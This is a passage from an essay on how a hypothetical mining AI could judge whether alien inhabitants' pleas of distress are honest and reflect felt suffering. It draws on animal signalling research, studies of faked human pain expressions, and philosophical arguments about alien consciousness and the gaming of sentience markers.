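Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accept the finding about rivals in the nest but dispute this last one. They argue that when parents separate, both go on to breed, and two sets of half siblings are worth as much to the chick as one set of full siblings (2 × 0.25 = 0.5). They repeated the analysis on 63 species, counting only the chance that both parents survive, and found no effect. *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* replies that the effects of death and divorce did not differ significantly in the original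 data, and that the original analysis had controlled for brood size, which Bebbington and Kingma suspected of producing the pattern. The charge of double counting seems right in one respect, because the new partners would also help feed the two later broods, so not all the offspring in them would be due to the chick's restraint.

The undisputed finding matters more for the AI because the settlers and the inhabitants share no genes. Species differ in many ways besides the number of chicks, but evidence from within a single species fits the same pattern, since starling chicks in larger broods stretched higher after the same wait. Competing to have one mine closed would therefore encourage communities to exaggerate their distress as well as waste their harvests.

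Greater anis are birds that nest communally, so adults often feed chicks that are not their own. According to *Begging is an honest signal of hunger*, the chicks' begging can still reveal hunger when they are unrelated to their caregivers. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido note that it does so mainly through the difference between the most intense begging and none.

How receivers respond to begging also depends on their circumstances. In a comparison of 143 species, Caro et al. found that parents in good, predictable environments prefer to feed the chicks that beg most, while parents in poor, unpredictable ones pay less attention to begging and go by size or other signs of quality. *Parental control*, a field experiment on great tits by Caro, Velasco and colleagues, also found that when food is plentiful, parents favor the chicks that beg most. If settlers behaved similarly, a colony that ran short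 of metal might stop heeding the inhabitants' pleas even though the pleas were as honest as before.

### Changing the price of a lie

In *Why not lie?* (2014), Polnaszek and Stephens tested whether payoffs affect honesty by changing them in a signaling game played by pairs of blue jays. A comparison between species can't show this causal effect. In each pair, the sender and receiver had conflicting interests, and the sender was free to lie. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's summary, honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when the cost was low.

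Polnaszek and Stephens designed the game to test the handicap principle, but the result fits signaling trade-off theory equally well, because making the signal more burdensome also makes lying more burdensome. The Budapest experiment by Számadó and colleagues varied the two burdens separately, and its results favored trade-off theory.

The jay experiment shows how quickly honesty can change, which the comparison of species could not. Trained birds became more or less honest within an experiment, without any evolution, depending on how burdensome signaling was. A signal that the inhabitants have long trusted among themselves could likewise become unreliable within weeks of the AI's arrival.

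### Faces in pain

Human pain is the closest case to the one the AI faces, because we can ask people what they feel. Amanda Williams, a clinical psychologist, argued in *Facial Expression of Pain* (2002) that the human facial expression of pain is an evolved display, distinct and recognizable from infancy to old age. Pain makes an injured person attend to escape and recovery even when no one else is present, but showing it is useful when others can help. Steinkopf pointed out in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Pain Communication* (2016) that because the display brings care, people can benefit from making it even when nothing hurts.

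People can partly control this display. Williams reviewed evidence that observers are better at detecting pain that someone is trying to hide than pain that is exaggerated or invented. She also questioned doctors' common inference that a patient who shows more pain to a sympathetic listener may be exaggerating. The patient may instead have been suppressing the pain in front of everyone else. The AI could make the same mistake if the inhabitants' displays grew stronger whenever its cameras were near. Both frauds and people in pain who think someone might help would produce that pattern.

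Faked pain looks much like real pain. Hill and Craig (2002), in *Detecting Deception in Pain Expressions*, filmed patients with low back pain while they showed genuine pain, faked it or tried to hide it. The faked expressions used largely the same facial movements as the genuine ones and differed mostly in subtle details of timing, such as lasting longer.

In *Automatic Decoding of Facial Movements Reveals Deceptive Pain Expressions*, Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues (2014) tested whether people and a computer program could tell real pain from faked pain. They filmed volunteers in real pain with an arm in ice water, and the same volunteers faking pain with an arm in warm water. Observers did no better than chance, and training raised their accuracy to 55%. The program, which measured facial movements frame by frame, reached 85%. It relied mainly on the timing of the movements, since the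 fakers' mouths opened and closed too regularly.

If the errors fall equally on real and faked pain, a verdict of "real" from a trained human observer would raise a 30% belief that the pain is real to only about 34%, while the same verdict from the program would raise it to about 71%. The 71% figure is probably too high outside the laboratory, because the volunteers had little at stake and no practice, the pain was of one kind, and nobody was trying to fool the program. A faker who knew that regular mouth movements were a sign of faking could rehearse irregular ones.

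The human observers had the same facial muscles as the volunteers and had felt pain themselves, so they recognized the expression at once, but this didn't help them tell whether it was genuine. Their poor performance is understandable, since people in ordinary life rarely judge a silent stranger's face on a screen. They know whether someone has had an accident and whether that person has complained before. Ignoring a friend's broken leg is also usually a worse mistake than helping someone who is pretending.

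The machine also depended on shared human anatomy. Its makers could train it only because they knew which films showed real pain, and they knew that because ice water hurts humans. The AI could collect thousands of hours of film of the inhabitants and measure every movement, but it could not confidently label any of the films "in pain". It could film accidents, in which an inhabitant is plainly injured and has had no time to plan a performance. A program trained on those films would learn to distinguish sudden injury from deliberate imitation of it, but labeling them "in pain" would still assume that the injuries hurt.

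### What carries over to aliens

None of these displays would help the AI interpret the inhabitants' displays. A stretched neck means hunger in a starling because of how starlings feed their young, and an alien might stretch upward when it is content. The measured levels of honesty in begging don't carry over either, since they differ greatly even between albatrosses and great tits, which are both birds.

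The link between honesty and conflict of interest is a better candidate for a rule that also holds for aliens. The models predict it without assuming anything about anatomy, and the comparison of 60 species supports it. The jay experiment also showed that honesty can depend on how much effort a signal takes, even when the behavior is learned rather than evolved. But all of this evidence comes from one planet, and most of it from birds.

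The AI could try to measure the link between competition and exaggeration among the inhabitants themselves, starting with a need it can check. It might compare requests for grain with the supplies in the barns, first in valleys that don't compete for the AI's help and then in valleys that compete for a single shipment. If requests reflected these supplies closely in the first group and loosely in the second, the AI could estimate how much this species exaggerates when rivals are present, and discount pleas about the mines more heavily where communities compete for relief. The estimate would be rough, because inhabitants who report accurately on barns or deaths may not report accurately on pain.

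## How distress signals work between species

Starling chicks beg from other starlings, and patients show their pain to other people. In both cases sender and receiver have similar bodies and a long shared history, which the AI and the inhabitants lack. The closest parallel on Earth is a signal between unrelated animals of different species that may never have met. In most of the well-studied cases, the sender benefits and the receiver is harmed. Biologists may find deception more interesting than honesty, so these cases illustrate how a receiver can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

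### Calls that exploit parental care

A female common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' own eggs or young out of the nest, and the warblers raise only the cuckoo. The chick needs as much food as a whole brood, but it can show its foster parents only one open mouth.

Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, investigated how a single cuckoo chick gets warblers to bring it as much food as a whole brood. Size alone doesn't explain it, because warblers brought less to a lone blackbird or song thrush chick, which is also large. They then played a recording of a cuckoo chick's rapid "si-si-si" call, which sounds like several hungry chicks, beside a lone blackbird chick. Times Higher Education reported that the recording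 raised the blackbird's food from one chick's share to a brood's share.

Reed warblers brought more food to a blackbird chick placed in their nest when recorded cuckoo begging calls were played beside it, although the recording did not make the chick any hungrier. Warblers bring more food when they hear more begging, which works well with their own chicks because more chicks make more noise. A single cuckoo chick sounds like a whole brood. Its call is partly accurate, since it does need a brood's worth of food, but the warblers are wrong about whose need they are meeting. An alien's plea could work by the same kind of sensory manipulation, even if the plea were true.

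Cats may do something similar with people. McComb, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *The cry embedded within the purr*, compared cats' purrs when seeking food with their purrs in other situations. They recorded 10 cats and played the purrs to 50 people at equal volume, according to Scientific American's *Manipulative meow*. The listeners, including those who had never owned a cat, judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. The difference was larger among owners, according to *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry, and sounds more urgent* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

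A cat's food-seeking purr contains a cry at a frequency of 220 to 520 hertz, much higher than the rumble around it. When McComb and colleagues removed only the cry, listeners found the purr less urgent. They suggest that the cry exploits a sensitivity that mammals have to the sounds of their young. They didn't test that explanation directly, and they measured people's opinions, not how soon the cats got fed.

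This kind of purr is a fairly honest signal that the cat wants food, but people hear extra urgency in it because it resembles a cry. If the AI learned from humans what urgency sounds like, it could rank the inhabitants' pain by how much they happened to sound like a human baby.

A faked cry of distress might also serve as bait. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* quotes the English poet Turberville, who wrote in 1575 that shrikes, which prey on small birds, make an "exceedingly lamentable crye" to draw other birds to them. This is an anecdote, and no experiment supports it.

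### Feigned injury

Some birds protect their nests by pretending to be hurt. A parent drags a wing as though it were broken, leads a predator such as a fox away from the eggs, and then flies off. The fox presumably follows because an injured bird would be an easy meal, so a display of injury can work on a receiver that has no concern for the sender. The inhabitants might likewise stage damage in one valley to draw the machines away from something they valued in another.

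De Framond, Brumm and colleagues (2022), in *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution*, searched the literature and surveyed ornithologists to find out which birds perform the display. They found 285 species in 52 families, spread so widely across the family tree that the display probably evolved several times independently. They paired each species with its closest relative that had no record of the display, and checked whether 16 traits differed between the two groups.

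De Framond and colleagues found that eight traits were associated with whether a bird species performs the broken-wing display, in which a parent feigns injury to draw predators away from its nest. Distance from the equator had the strongest effect. They estimate that the display occurs in 34% of species whose ranges extend no farther than 30 degrees from the equator, and in 60% of those whose ranges reach between 50 and 80 degrees. These figures overstate how common the display is among birds as a whole, because the study paired displaying species with non-displaying ones, which made displaying species about half of the sample. De Framond and colleagues think latitude may matter because more nest predators hunt by day outside the tropics, and a predator has to see the display to fall for it. Birds with exposed nests were also more likely to display than birds with hidden ones.

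These results fit the idea that bluffing evolves where it is advantageous. But four of the eight associations were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. For example, they expected the display to be more common in open country, where parents can see a predator coming, but found it slightly more common in dense vegetation. Some species may also use the display without anyone having reported it.

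The display's repeated evolution is more relevant to aliens than its links with particular traits. Because it has evolved many times, it is more likely to result from the situation itself than from an accident of one lineage. In that situation, a mobile parent has something valuable it can't move and faces a predator that prefers easy prey. The same situation could arise on other planets. But all of these cases are in birds, and the researchers note that feigned injury isn't widespread in any other group of land vertebrates.

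### False alarms that keep working

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, steals food by giving false alarms. It follows foraging animals such as meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and gives true alarm calls when it sees a predator. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give an alarm with no predator in sight. The animal runs for cover, and the drongo takes the food.

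For *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) watched 64 drongos in the Kalahari Desert for almost 850 hours and saw 688 attempted thefts. Stolen food makes up 23% of the drongos' diet by weight. The population uses 51 types of call in false alarms, and 45 of these types copy the alarms of other species. Each drongo knows 17 types on average.

To test the effect of varying alarm calls, the researchers gave babblers food and played each of them three calls, 20 minutes apart. The babblers went back to eating sooner after the third call if all three were the same type, but stayed on guard as long as before if the third was different. Wild drongos take advantage of this. In 151 repeated attempts to steal food from the same target, they changed their call about three quarters of the time, and were more likely to change it after a failure. Science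 News reports that switching made the next attempt more than four times as likely to succeed, although the comparison covers only 60 attempts.

The victims keep listening even when many alarms are false because true alarms are so valuable to them. If a babbler loses 100 times as much by ignoring a real hawk as by abandoning a beetle, fleeing is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 100 is true. In the burnt-harvest example, the AI would gain by granting pleas only if at least one in five were true, but that threshold would be lower if the suffering at stake were much worse.

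The babblers also lose trust in the type of call, not in the drongo making it. An AI that kept a separate record for each kind of complaint could make the same mistake. If it stopped believing each kind after catching two false complaints, a community that complained only of dust could deceive it twice, but one that complained of dust, then noise, then shaking ground, and so on through 17 subjects, could deceive it 34 times. If the AI kept its records by community instead, and knew which community was speaking, each community could deceive it only twice. Flower and colleagues expect that victims able to recognize individuals would judge them on their whole record, and that evolution would then favor deceivers that disguise their identity.

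Wider distrust can hurt innocent senders. The cuckoo finch, another bird that lays its eggs in other species' nests, looks like a harmless neighbor called a bishop. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, researchers put models of both birds near the nests of prinias, small birds that the finch exploits. The prinias were as aggressive toward the bishop model as toward the finch model, and seeing either one increased their chance of throwing out eggs by the same amount. An AI that had been deceived by one species might likewise trust honest inhabitants less if their messages were similar.

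### Deer that come to a seal's cry

The biologists Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede studied how deer respond to other species' distress calls when the callers aren't exploiting them. Over two summers on a Canadian farm, they played recordings of infant mammals in distress to herds of mule deer and white-tailed deer. *Deer mothers are sensitive to infant distress vocalizations of diverse mammalian species* (2014) reports that mothers approached the speaker when they heard young marmots, seals, cats, bats and humans. According to Scientific American, they did so as long as the cry was close in pitch to their own fawns' cries. The mothers had probably never heard a seal pup, since deer and seals don't live in the same habitats.

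A seal pup's cry is a signal to its mother but only a cue to deer. Seals gain nothing when a deer approaches, so evolution has not shaped their cries to mislead deer.

Deer can respond correctly to seals because the two are distantly related. *Effect of pitch range on dogs' response* explains that infant distress cries are usually high and loud across vertebrates, perhaps because infants have little control over the muscles of their vocal folds. Deer and seals inherited those vocal folds from a common ancestor, along with helpless young and mothers that feed them. A deer mother's rule for responding to fawns therefore works fairly well for seal pups. The rule has limits even among mammals, since a listener may ignore a call too far outside its own species' pitch range. A deer would probably not respond to a pup whose cry was much higher than a fawn's, however great the pup's distress.

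Aliens would share no ancestor with animals on Earth, and they may have no vocal folds, no helpless young and no sounds at all. Those that make noises in air might still sound harsh when in agony, because tissue that vibrates under great strain tends to make a harsh sound. But a harsh noise can also come from excitement or aggression, as it does in a football crowd. Nobody can test whether agony sounds harsh on other planets without a second, independent origin of life to study.

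Experience, as well as kinship, can help one species understand another. Meerkats flee at a drongo's alarm call, though a mammal and a bird are far more distantly related than a deer and a seal. The two species live side by side and have predators in common, so meerkats can learn which calls come before a hawk appears. The AI and the inhabitants have no such experience of each other.

### Receivers with no shared history

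A receiver needs a rule for deciding when to help, such as "bring more food when the begging gets faster" or "approach a cry of about this pitch". Any animal that can produce the right sound or movement can then get the help, even if its species had no part in shaping the rule. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which great tits fed their young more often when they heard the begging calls of shiny cowbird chicks. Shiny cowbirds also leave their young for other birds to raise, but they live in the Americas and great tits live in the Old World, so the tits had no history with cowbirds and no reason to have evolved a defense.

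Defenses against deception can evolve when contact lasts long enough. Drongos, which deceive many other animals, are also deceived by the African cuckoo, whose eggs look almost exactly like theirs. But each female drongo lays eggs with her own distinctive color and pattern, and a cuckoo's egg rarely matches the nest it lands in. *When perfection isn't enough* estimates that drongos reject the cuckoo's egg in 93.7% of cases. Other hosts still accept eggs that look nothing like their own. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* attributes such differences to two causes. Some species have not yet had time to evolve defenses, and in others defenses would do the hosts more harm than good.

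Individual learning is much faster. Babblers began to discount a repeated alarm within 40 minutes. Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds in whose nests bronze-cuckoos lay eggs, abandon the cuckoo chick at 40% of nests, and a University of Cambridge research group reports that they get better at recognizing one as they gain experience with their own young. But this kind of learning depends on feedback. A babbler that runs from a false alarm can see that no hawk arrives, and a fairy-wren knows what its own chicks are like. The AI would get no such feedback, since it can't check whether a plea was true.

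Deliberate study could replace experience, as it did for the program that learned from labeled examples to distinguish real from faked pain. At first contact, however, the AI has neither labeled examples nor generations of experience with the inhabitants.

If the AI consists of many machines that all follow the same rule, whatever deceives one will deceive the rest. Young great spotted cuckoos, which magpies raise, benefit in a similar way. Adult birds often attack unrelated young that beg from them, but *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports that 43% of the observed feedings of young cuckoos came from magpies other than their foster parents.

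A rule for responding to distress can also fail in the opposite direction with an unfamiliar sender, by ignoring or misreading genuine need. Tian and colleagues expected barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, to feed their young more when they heard cuckoo chicks. They played recordings beside nests in northeastern China for an hour at a time and counted the parents' visits. Fathers fed their chicks less often when they heard cuckoo calls than when they heard swallow calls or no recording. Mothers did the same when the calls came from cuckoos that warblers had raised. The cuckoo recordings were about 4 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, which might explain part of the difference between those two, but not why parents fed their chicks less than they did with no recording. Inhabitants in real agony could similarly produce a display that made the AI less likely to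 help.

### What a new sender doesn't yet know

The sender is also at a disadvantage at first contact, because it doesn't know the receiver's rule. Cuckoos have to adjust to their hosts, and researchers have recorded common cuckoos in the nests of 276 species, according to *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls*. *A host-race difference in begging calls of nestling cuckoos Cuculus canorus* (Madden and Davies, 2006) compared common cuckoo chicks from reed warbler nests with those from the nests of dunnocks, another small songbird, and found that the two groups beg differently. Moving chicks between hosts showed that the difference comes from experience, not fixed genes.

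Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos call like the chicks of their usual host, the fairy-wren. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how, when researchers move them to a buff-rumped thornbill's nest, their calls change over the following days until they closely resemble those of thornbill chicks. Drongos adjust their false alarm calls from one theft to the next. Cats may also learn what works on their owners, though nobody knows how much of the cry-like sound in their purr they learn and how much they inherit.

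Early messages from the inhabitants may therefore be better evidence than later ones. In the table below, the chance that the mining hurts the inhabitants is 30% before any message, and a plea "gets through" if it has the features that the AI treats as signs of distress. The other figures are invented. They are based on the assumptions that sufferers are at first more likely than others to include those features, because they are trying to describe something real, and that everyone learns to include them by watching the AI's reactions for a year.

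| | Sufferers who get through | Non-sufferers who get through | Belief after a plea gets through | Belief if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First messages | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| After a year | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |

The same learning that makes genuine sufferers easier to understand also makes their pleas worthless as evidence. An AI that relied only on first messages would still miss four in ten suffering populations, because those populations had not yet learned to make themselves understood.

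Early messages can also be deceptive. The young bronze-cuckoo's first calls are well suited to deceiving fairy-wrens, though they are not tailored to thornbills. The inhabitants may similarly have learned to exaggerate to one another, and they could carry that habit into their first plea to the AI. Senders who plan ahead can also learn what the machines respond to before they transmit, for example by watching how the machines react when an animal wanders into a pit.

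The evidence least tailored to the AI would be what the inhabitants said to one another before they knew the machines existed. Like the seal pup's cry to the deer, it would not have been meant for the AI. But the deer recognized the pup's cry because it resembled a fawn's, and the AI would have no such resemblance by which to identify the inhabitants' cries of pain.

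## From a reliable signal to felt suffering

Suppose the AI finds a plea that the inhabitants would never make unless the mining harmed them. It then knows that they need the mining to stop, but not whether they feel pain. In the burnt-harvest example, the fire showed only whether relief was worth 0.8 or 0.3 to the inhabitants. Relief from agony could be worth 0.8, but so could relief from a dust that painlessly made them sterile. Biologists usually measure such values in surviving offspring, not in how an animal feels.

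### Plants, fungi and false warnings

When caterpillars chew a tomato plant, other tomato plants that share its network of root fungi produce more defensive enzymes. Some researchers think the plant under attack is warning its neighbors. Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, asked whether evolution would favor such a warning. In their model, plants grow in small patches. Herbivores attack one plant in each patch first, and that plant can use some of its resources to send a signal. Its neighbors can then build defenses, and they lose less by doing so than they would if they were attacked without defenses.

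The model's plants don't evolve to send honest warnings. Seeds that land near their parent grow up among relatives, which should favor helping neighbors. But those relatives also compete with the helper's own seeds for ground, and the two effects cancel. Honest warnings can last if plants send them only to relatives, but biologists disagree about how well plants recognize their kin. Selection can favor false warnings for a while, since a plant that signals an attack when there is none makes its rivals waste resources on defense. The rivals then evolve to ignore the signal, so false warnings don't last. Nobody has tested for false warnings in nature, and none have been observed.

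The fungus is a more reliable sender. It trades nutrients for the plants' carbon, so it benefits when they are healthy. In the model, selection can favor a fungus that detects an attack on one plant and warns the others, if the benefit of better trade outweighs the burden of detecting and warning. Selection never favors a fungus that gives false warnings, because they would weaken the plants it lives on.

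The fungus's warning is therefore an honest signal even by the strict definition, but the model can't show whether a fungus or a plant feels anything. Its equations have terms for the damage an attack does, the costs of signaling and defense, and the share of plants that move to a new patch. Adding a term for what a plant feels wouldn't change the results, because the plants' behavior and its effects on their offspring already determine those results.

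An honest third party like the fungus would be useful to the AI, but a trader who profits from the inhabitants' good health wouldn't fill that role, because a false alarm about the mines would win the inhabitants their land, whereas false alarms harm the fungus's partners. In the model, a plant can also gain by suppressing the chemical traces of an attack if those traces would help its rivals enough. Competing communities might likewise hide their injuries, and the AI would see no sign of them.

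### The missing premise

The argument from a reliable report to felt suffering has three premises:

1. The inhabitants would rarely send this report unless they were in a particular state.
2. That state is harm from the mining.
3. The inhabitants feel that harm, and it feels bad.

The mining makes the inhabitants suffer if their report tracks some state, that state is harm from the mining, and they feel the harm. Signaling theory can support the first claim, once the AI knows what the sender would gain or lose by a false report. It can help with the second, although the AI also needs other observations to rule out that the report tracks lost land instead. It can't show that the inhabitants feel the harm.

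That last premise combines two claims, that the inhabitants are conscious and that this kind of harm feels bad to them. The second doesn't follow from the first. People with a rare genetic condition that prevents them from feeling pain are fully conscious, but they can break a bone without noticing. Mining dust might similarly harm a whole species of conscious beings without feeling bad to them.

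The size of this gap limits what any signal can achieve. Suppose a good report has raised the AI's belief that the mining harms the inhabitants to 79%, as in the earlier example. Suppose the AI is also 95% confident that they are conscious, and 80% confident that conscious beings of their kind would feel such harm as bad. The chance that the mining makes them suffer is then 0.79 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 60%. If the inhabitants burned enough grain to make the AI certain of the harm, the figure would rise only to 76%. Burning more grain could not raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about whether they are conscious and would feel the harm as bad, not whether their report is honest.

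In an essay carried by York University's news site, YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch offer some support for the claim that harm feels bad. They observe that the intensity of human feelings roughly matches biological need. A serious injury, for example, hurts much more than an uncomfortable seat. They argue that natural selection is the only known process that could produce such a good fit. If selection also shaped the inhabitants, and they are conscious, serious harm should generally feel serious to them.

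Even in humans, however, pain matches harm only loosely. A kidney stone can cause agony and then pass without lasting damage, while a tumor can grow for years unnoticed. The match is probably worst for dangers that a species' ancestors never met. People can receive a fatal dose of radiation without feeling the exposure itself, and the dust from the AI's machines would be just as new to the inhabitants. It might be killing them painlessly or causing excruciating pain without harming them. We also can't rely on natural selection to have matched pain to harm in a species that has redesigned its own nervous system.

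### Why the AI should presume that the inhabitants are conscious

A separate argument supports the claim that the inhabitants are conscious, and it requires no theory of what consciousness is. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) call a species behaviorally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, all defined by outward behavior. Inhabitants who farm, build transmitters and agree on a joint plea easily qualify.

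Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that such species arise at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. They then take cosmologists' default assumption that humans don't occupy a special place in the universe and apply it to minds: "Among behaviorally sophisticated entities, we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness." If humans were conscious and nearly all the other species felt nothing, we would be inexplicably lucky.

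This doesn't rule out that, say, a tenth of these species are conscious, since humans would then have been only a little lucky. Schwitzgebel and Pober respond that it would be simpler if the line between conscious and nonconscious species followed some important difference between them. An AI should therefore presume that the inhabitants are conscious unless it finds such a difference, such as being incapable of flexible learning or being solid wood inside.

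Critics can ask why behaviorally sophisticated species are the right comparison, since humans are known to be unusual within some other groups, such as things that contain carbon. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the principle applies only where we lack evidence that we are special, and we have no such evidence when we compare ourselves with sophisticated aliens.

A harder objection is that perhaps only a conscious species can ask whether it was lucky to be conscious. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that all of a thousand sophisticated species are conscious and a 50% chance that only one is. If humans are like a random pick from the thousand, they are a thousand times as likely to be conscious if all the species are, so the fact that humans are conscious raises the AI's probability that all are from 50% to 99.9%. But if only conscious species can ask the question, whoever asks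 it will be conscious in either case, and the probability stays at 50%.

Schwitzgebel and Pober recognize that their principle is useless here if "observer" means a conscious being, so they define observers by their behavior. A critic who doubts that anyone could have turned out to be a nonconscious observer has little reason to accept that definition. Their appeal to simplicity is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on how humans came to be in the sample. If species with such similar abilities had very different inner lives, something would have to explain the difference. This seems a good reason for the AI to start with a high estimate, though perhaps not 99.9%.

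The presumption would apply equally to inhabitants who had never sent a message, so it can't show that a particular complaint is true. Conscious beings can lie, and a coordinated lie takes the same planning, communication and cooperation that make the inhabitants count as sophisticated. The presumption also doesn't show that the dust hurts them. In the calculation above, it supports the 95% figure but not the 79% or the 80%.

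Schwitzgebel and Pober extend the argument to simpler life. If we think certain animals on Earth are conscious, we should presume that similarly complex alien animals are too. The AI should therefore also consider animals that graze near the mines and can't send it a plea.

### Inhabitants who copy human distress

Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for mimics. In their analysis, mimicry involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. For example, the viceroy butterfly is a mimic, the monarch is its model, and birds are the receivers. The monarch's wing pattern indicates that it is toxic, so birds infer toxicity from the pattern and avoid monarchs. The viceroy has its pattern because of how birds react to monarchs, so the pattern isn't good evidence that a viceroy is toxic. Some viceroys may still be toxic, since a mimic can have the feature that its appearance suggests.

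Suppose the inhabitants have been collecting human broadcasts for a century and have learned to scream like a person with severe burns. The burned person is the model, the inhabitants are the mimics, the AI is the receiver, and agony is the feature it infers. The inhabitants scream this way because of how humans and their machines react to human screams, so the scream would be poor evidence of agony.

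Schwitzgebel and Pober note that their argument would apply to an extraterrestrial mimic, but its force depends on how much the mimic has copied. Inhabitants who copied only the scream would still farm, build and cooperate for reasons unrelated to human listeners, so the AI should presume that they are conscious and discount only the scream. If they built a machine to plead for them and modeled its whole manner on human victims, the AI would have no such reason to presume that the machine was conscious.

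Using human words isn't always mimicry. Children learn the word "hurt" by imitating adults, but they normally say it because something hurts, and an inhabitant could likewise learn English to describe a real pain. The AI could check whether the reports vary with conditions, such as growing more desperate where the dust is thicker. If they do, something besides human habits is probably shaping them, although a careful mimic could produce the same pattern. Mistakes would reveal copying more clearly. If a species without lungs complained of shortness of breath, it probably copied the complaint from a human.

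Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should assume by default that newly encountered aliens aren't mimics, because mimicry arises only under special conditions. This default is reasonable for a species that has never heard of humans. But inhabitants who have studied human broadcasts and want human machines to leave have a model to copy, a receiver to deceive and a motive to do so. The AI should not rely on the default for them.

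### Senders who know the criteria

Andrews and Birch describe the same difficulty for scientists who test whether other beings have feelings. To find out whether an animal such as a crab feels pain, researchers check whether it tends its wounds, whether it gives up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus only when the stimulus is severe enough, and whether it comes to prefer a place where it has received a painkiller. Any one of these markers could occur without feeling, but several together make a stronger case, as several symptoms do in a medical diagnosis. Burning the harvest resembles giving up something valued, so a costly plea may be some evidence of pain as well as of need.

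This method fails if the sender knows the markers and benefits from displaying them. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. They described it with language models in mind, which learn from vast amounts of human writing that shows what people find convincing. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) explains that the joint appearance of the markers then has two possible explanations. The system may have feelings, or it may have information about what persuades people and a goal that persuasion would serve. The second explanation doesn't require any intent to deceive. Birch describes a robot at Imperial College London that makes pained faces when doctors in training press on it. A visitor unfamiliar with the project might be horrified, although the robot only converts pressure into programmed expressions.

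Researchers don't have to ask whether an animal such as a mouse knows what humans find persuasive, as Birch points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*. The same would be true of aliens who had never heard of humans. But aliens who had intercepted a century of human broadcasts, including lectures on how to recognize pain in crabs, would be more like the language model.

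Even a small chance of gaming greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the AI initially gives a 50% chance that a species can feel pain. Each marker appears in 80% of species that can and 20% of those that can't, independently of the others. The table shows the probability of pain the AI should assign if the species displays every marker on the AI's list. The last column assumes a 10% chance that the species knows the list and displays everything on it, whether or not it feels pain.

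| Markers, all displayed | Belief that the species feels pain, no gaming | Belief with a 10% chance of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 52% |

If gaming is possible, a perfect score on a long list is worse evidence than a perfect score on a short one. Species that feel pain would usually lack a few markers on a list of twenty, so a species that displays all twenty has probably studied the list. Birch noticed something similar when he managed a charity's finances and tried to avoid investing in fossil fuels. Oil companies had learned to meet the criteria of funds that were supposed to exclude them. He points out that a company would probably score perfectly on an imperfect list only by gaming it.

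One way around the problem is to test a sender that has had no chance to learn the criteria. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, whose proposal Birch discusses, would keep a machine away from human writing about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and swapping bodies. They expect a conscious being to grasp these ideas easily because it has experiences of its own. Birch objects that language models need huge bodies of text to function, and nobody could check that much text thoroughly enough. The inhabitants, however, had a history before they encountered humans, so any ghost stories in their old books didn't come from us.

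Old pharmacy records might be more useful, because they could reveal pain in particular. If the inhabitants had long bought a drug for injuries that it didn't heal, the most likely reason would be that it made the injuries hurt less. The AI could learn this even if their cries didn't resemble human ones. If sales then rose near the mines before anyone knew the AI was looking, that would be evidence that the mining causes them pain. However, the drug might only calm fear or help patients sleep.

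Birch's own remedy is to look for features of how a system processes information, which would be harder to fake than behavior. But existing theories of consciousness rest mostly on evidence from humans, and Andrews and Birch think that such evidence can't show which features are essential to consciousness. They recommend comparing animals in which feeling may have evolved independently, such as octopuses, insects and vertebrates. Until that research succeeds, an AI that examined an inhabitant's brain wouldn't know which features to look for.

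Inhabitants in agony who had learned the AI's list of markers would have a strong reason to display them all, so evidence that a sender is gaming the markers isn't evidence that it feels nothing.

### Sincere exaggeration

Senders can also mislead a receiver without knowing its criteria or intending to deceive it. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that humans evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Conscious liars may give themselves away through small signs, and lying takes mental effort. People who believe their own story avoid both problems and may face less retaliation if others discover the truth. The idea was plausible when the paper was published, but little research had directly tested whether self-deception helps people deceive others.

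If they are right, an AI that punished lies but forgave sincere mistakes would favor communities that had convinced themselves their false claims were true. The policy still seems fair, but the AI shouldn't expect it to make reports more accurate.

Selection could also change what a sender feels, which matters more morally than changing what it believes. Suppose the dust does the same damage in two valleys, with a severity of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inhabitants of the first valley feel pain of 0.4, but they have come to remember it as worse and sincerely report 0.7. In the second valley, ancestors who felt more pain from their injuries begged more convincingly and raised more young, so their descendants now feel and report pain of 0.7.

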